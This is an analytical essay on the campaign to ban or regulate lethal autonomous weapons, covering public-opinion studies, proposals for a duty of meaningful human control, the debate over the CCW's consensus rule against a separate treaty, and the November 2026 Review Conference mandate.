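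*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, used an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China to test whether Americans were unusually permissive because the enemy was a terrorist group. The Peace Research Center Prague reported that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Support was higher overall in China.

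The survey by Jungherr and colleagues is more favourable to a moral argument. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, ranging from decision support to lethal force without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was associated with opposition to this use, though it had little bearing on attitudes to military AI in general. Some people therefore do object on principle to the weapons the campaign wants to stop, but the experiments give reason to doubt how well that objection would survive evidence that the machines make fewer mistakes.

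The campaign does use the language of dignity. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes its 2024 warning that such technology can "dehumanize" targets and reduce them "to data points". Campaigners had made similar arguments before 2019, so the warning does not show that they were following Rosert and Sauer.

### A duty of human control

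As a second remedy, Rosert and Sauer wanted humanitarian law to impose a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than ban certain weapons. This duty would apply to the drone in the example above both in the morning and in the afternoon, and nobody would first have to decide what class of weapon it belongs to.

What counts as control would depend on the situation. Sauer argues that a frigate's crew at sea can switch its defences to automatic for a short time, against incoming missiles only, and still be in control, because they have set narrow limits on what the system can do. In a city, he argues, a person who understands the situation should trigger every shell that an AI-assisted tank gun fires. He therefore proposes combining minimum design standards for weapons with rules for how soldiers use them in particular circumstances.

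Requiring "meaningful human control" removes the need to define a class of weapons, but states can agree on the phrase while disagreeing about what makes control meaningful. A soldier who approves a computer's suggestions without time to check them has only nominal control, and an inspector cannot see this from outside, just as he cannot see autonomy. The demand also makes a poor slogan by Rosert and Sauer's standard that a frame should be simple, concrete and emotional, and the dignity argument would have to supply the emotion.

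The campaign was already moving in this direction. Its member Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and in 2019 the campaign published proposed elements of a treaty that began with a general obligation to maintain such control. The proposal also included prohibitions on weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, and specific duties to keep control over other systems that select and attack targets. Rosert and Sauer acknowledged the proposal and urged the campaign to go further.

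Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, still asks for a combination of this kind. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. The Red Cross committee adopted a similar position in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it proposed limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate, and a requirement that people be able to supervise them and switch them off.

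Both positions make human control central, as Rosert and Sauer recommended, but they also keep prohibitions. These prohibitions depend on what a weapon attacks and whether people can control it, so they avoid much of the trouble of defining a class of weapon. The same drone could be lawful when its software searches for radar stations and unlawful when it searches for people. Sauer took a similar view in 2021. He thought that the choice of targets mattered more than the degree of autonomy, and that using such weapons against people was generally unacceptable.

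## Autonomous weapons: whether to leave Geneva or change its voting rule

By 2019 the campaign was losing patience with the CCW talks in Geneva. In a statement to delegates that June, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it warned that if they refused to negotiate, willing states would "move down another path" with the campaign's help. Opponents of landmines had already gone outside the CCW, but Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to do so with autonomous weapons.

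### The case for staying in 2020

Rosert and Sauer gave two main reasons. Research on norms suggests that a new norm spreads quickly only once about a third of all states, including some influential ones, have accepted it. That is about 64 of the United Nations' 193 members, and the campaign had 30. The effort also lacked a leader like Canada on landmines or Norway on cluster munitions. Both countries had stayed fairly quiet on autonomous weapons, and supporters in the global South had not formed a coalition with Western states.

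The cluster munitions ban counts against the first reason. When the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree on talks about these weapons in 2006, only 25 states backed a declaration that Sweden presented at the end. Norway announced on the last day that it would start negotiations elsewhere, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that some feared too few states would come. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), 46 states endorsed the goal of a treaty in Oslo the following February, and 107 adopted one in Dublin in May 2008.

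Norway left Geneva with fewer supporters than the campaign against autonomous weapons had in 2020, and even the 46 supporters in Oslo were less than a quarter of the world's states. Most of its support came after it left. A norm may need the support of a third of all states to spread, but Norway began without that much.

The cluster munitions precedent supports Rosert and Sauer on leadership. Norway paid for poorer states to attend, and a core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru helped it draft the texts. Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon only months earlier, so the harm was fresh in people's minds. In 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had enough supporting states, but it had no state leading it as Norway had and no recent example of comparable harm.

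### Majority voting inside the CCW

Rosert and Sauer wanted the parties to stay in Geneva and change the voting rule, but their article has only a few lines on this. Rosert set out the legal case for the change in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021).

She argues that consensus is a custom, not an explicit rule. Article 8 of the CCW requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and rule 34 of the conference's rules of procedure refers back to Article 8. States adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote, not because they had chosen consensus. Later delegates nevertheless concluded that every protocol needs the same general consent. In 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised that the failure to agree on a procedure in 1980 did not bind later conferences, which were free to choose another one.

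Rosert proposes that the parties first take a procedural decision to allow voting. She cites rule 18, under which a majority of the parties forms a quorum for that decision. A quorum is normally the number that must be present, so the rule may not settle how many must vote in favour. The parties would then still aim for consensus on matters of substance, but could fall back on a two-thirds vote, or 86 of the 128 parties.

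Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, took a narrower view on the blog Disarmament Insight in 2011. He thought it clear that adopting a protocol requires consensus, though the convention words this oddly, but less clear that lesser decisions do. States that opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 had accepted that one result because they had few objections to the text, and had reserved their position for the future. Caughley pointed to rule 32, which allows a motion on whether the conference is competent to adopt a proposal, and to rule 20, under which a president's ruling stands unless the conference overrules it.

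A bold president could use these rules to declare that a mandate for negotiations needs only a majority, and leave it to opponents to overturn the ruling. A vote on a mandate would be easier to defend than a vote on a finished protocol.

Article 8 offers another way to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained that states can send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must ask all the parties for their views. If 65 or more agree, a negotiating conference follows, which no single country can prevent and which states outside the CCW may attend. But the conference would still have to adopt its protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, so the dispute about consensus would return.

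Even if the legal argument is right, opponents can obstruct the procedure. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of an expert meeting, ostensibly because sanctions prevented its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the five days, and delegates held the rest of the meeting informally. In July, Russia and India tried to stop a non-governmental organisation from commenting on the draft report. Russia would presumably resist at least as strongly a change that abolished its veto.

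A vote also cannot force outvoted states to join a protocol. According to Rosert, the CCW had 125 parties in January 2021, while its protocols had between 95 and 118. A protocol adopted over Russian and American objections would bind neither country, so the CCW would lose its main advantage over a separate treaty. Rosert answers that opponents who keep hearing the arguments gradually adjust their positions, and that they would not do so if supporters met without them. That may be true of some governments, but Russia had been hearing these arguments since 2014.

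The frustrated majority also showed little interest in deciding by vote. At the 2021 Review Conference, Switzerland and 15 other states complained that the consensus practice was being abused, but they asked only that states invoke it "responsibly and seldom", not that the conference give it up.

### The case for a separate treaty

Human Rights Watch drew the opposite conclusion in 2022 and wanted willing states to negotiate elsewhere. They could do so independently, as they had on landmines and cluster munitions, or through the UN General Assembly, as they had on nuclear weapons. Participants would commit at the outset to producing a treaty, set a deadline and decide by a two-thirds vote if necessary. States never needed to vote in the landmine and cluster munition talks, but Human Rights Watch argued that the possibility of a vote kept governments flexible. The nuclear talks required one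 because the Netherlands opposed the final text.

The obvious objection to a treaty negotiated outside Geneva is that the most important armies would stay out of it. Human Rights Watch replied that more than half of the states with stockpiles of cluster munitions had taken part in the Oslo talks, and that a strong treaty also influences states that don't join. The nuclear ban treaty is a less encouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state joined the negotiations. Influence on outsiders also depends on stigma, and Rosert and Sauer had good reason to think that a software function is harder to stigmatise than a mine. A separate treaty could therefore set a clear standard for its members but change little about how Russia or the United States fights.

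Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had tested the "killer robots" label, thought campaigners had never expected to persuade the opponents in Geneva. In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, written for World Politics Review after the 2021 conference, she described the CCW as a place to recruit friendly governments. Its Review Conferences bring together the diplomats who work on inhumane weapons, and campaigners get to know them in hallways and at side events. She saw the years in Geneva as preparation for going elsewhere, a move that a public failure helps to justify.

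Carpenter was puzzled that campaigners against autonomous weapons had taken so long to leave Geneva. They had stayed through two failed Review Conferences, whereas campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had each left after one. She blamed the pandemic's disruption of informal contacts, the lack of documented victims, the lack of a great power in the lead, and disagreements among activists about what exactly was wrong with the weapons, for which she cited Rosert and Sauer. She also agreed with them that the effort still needed a state willing to host and pay for separate talks. She wrongly predicted that governments would next meet about a treaty somewhere other than Geneva.

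### From the 2021 conference to November 2026

Rosert and Sauer treated the December 2021 Review Conference as the deadline, and it failed much as they had feared. Most parties wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The conference told the experts only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

In 2023 the parties gave the group of experts a somewhat firmer task: to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair turned this into a "rolling text", a draft the group revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, which they wanted to hold within the CCW.

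The General Assembly decides by vote, so states could have used it to get around the veto, but they did not start treaty talks there. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that some states had weakened that year's resolution, so that formal work towards an instrument stayed in the CCW for the time being. The resolution urged the experts to finish early, preferably by the end of 2025. They did not agree on a text until September 2026, and it was non-binding. By then, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

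In October 2026 seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in favour and nine abstained. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

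The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The fullest account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and some of his details are hallway reports. He describes how the proposed mandate changed:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
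|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
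| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

According to Løvold, the majority made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The Russian delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

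News agencies confirm the outcome, though not each step. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Reuters reported that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Like Løvold, The Guardian singled out Russia's objections in the last hours, reporting that an all-night session had failed to overcome them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

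The mandate gives states two years to draw up an instrument. It does not settle whether the instrument will be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, or whether it will prohibit anything. Thöni expected the work to establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate, but any party can still block a binding text in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts' mandate has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to elements of an instrument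 in 2023 and now to an instrument itself. At that pace, however, the weapons will be in wide use long before a treaty is ready.

### Whether supporters could now leave

By Rosert and Sauer's tests, the conditions for leaving Geneva look far better than they did in 2020. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign's website ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is well above a third of all states, though the count includes states that are open to a binding protocol as well as those that support one. The group of seven states includes both Western and Latin American countries, the kind of coalition that Rosert and Sauer had found missing. Four of its members, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions.

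Supporters also seem numerous enough to change the procedure. The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September exceed the 65 needed to call a conference under Article 8. If at least 86 of the 98 states are parties, they could also meet Rosert's two-thirds threshold. Neither Løvold nor the news agencies report that anyone tried to force a vote in November.

These totals do not show how many countries would join a separate treaty. A government may favour a CCW protocol because Russia and the United States would have to accept it too, and may refuse to bind itself without them. The 42 countries for which Brazil spoke had asked for talks inside the CCW. The 163 votes in October are even weaker evidence, because that resolution called for "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding, and a General Assembly vote does not commit any country to a treaty.

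It also remains unclear who would lead talks outside Geneva. The seven governments led an effort to start negotiations in Geneva, and a New York forum in September that six governments co-sponsored had the same aim, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Norway made a bigger commitment on the last day of the failed conference in 2006, when it offered to host talks elsewhere and to carry on without the major powers. None of the reports from November 2026 mentions a similar offer.

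### Strategy or great-power opposition

Perhaps the campaign's strategy hardly mattered, and the talks stalled because powerful states did not want to give up the weapons. The record since 2021 strongly supports this explanation. Backing for a binding rule grew from 30 governments to nearly 100, although the two counts measure slightly different things, and the opponents still got the wording they wanted. One diplomat said that military powers had managed to impose many obstacles, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). It is hard to believe that an appeal to dignity, or a better slogan than "killer robots", would have changed Russia's position.

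Fewer states are now prepared to object in public, though. Of the eight that the campaign listed in 2019 as firmly against negotiating a treaty, only Israel, Russia and the United States voted against the October 2026 resolution. Australia, France, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom did not. The resolution's softer wording made it easier not to oppose, so the vote does not prove that campaigners changed these states' minds.

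Opposition from the major powers explains the deadlock in Geneva better than it explains why no treaty exists anywhere. Other governments went ahead with the landmine and cluster munition treaties although Russia, China and the United States did not join. They have not done so on autonomous weapons, even though Russia and the United States could not veto talks outside Geneva. The campaign's strategy could still matter here, because campaigners can press friendly governments to host talks and persuade hesitant ones that a treaty without the major powers is worth having.
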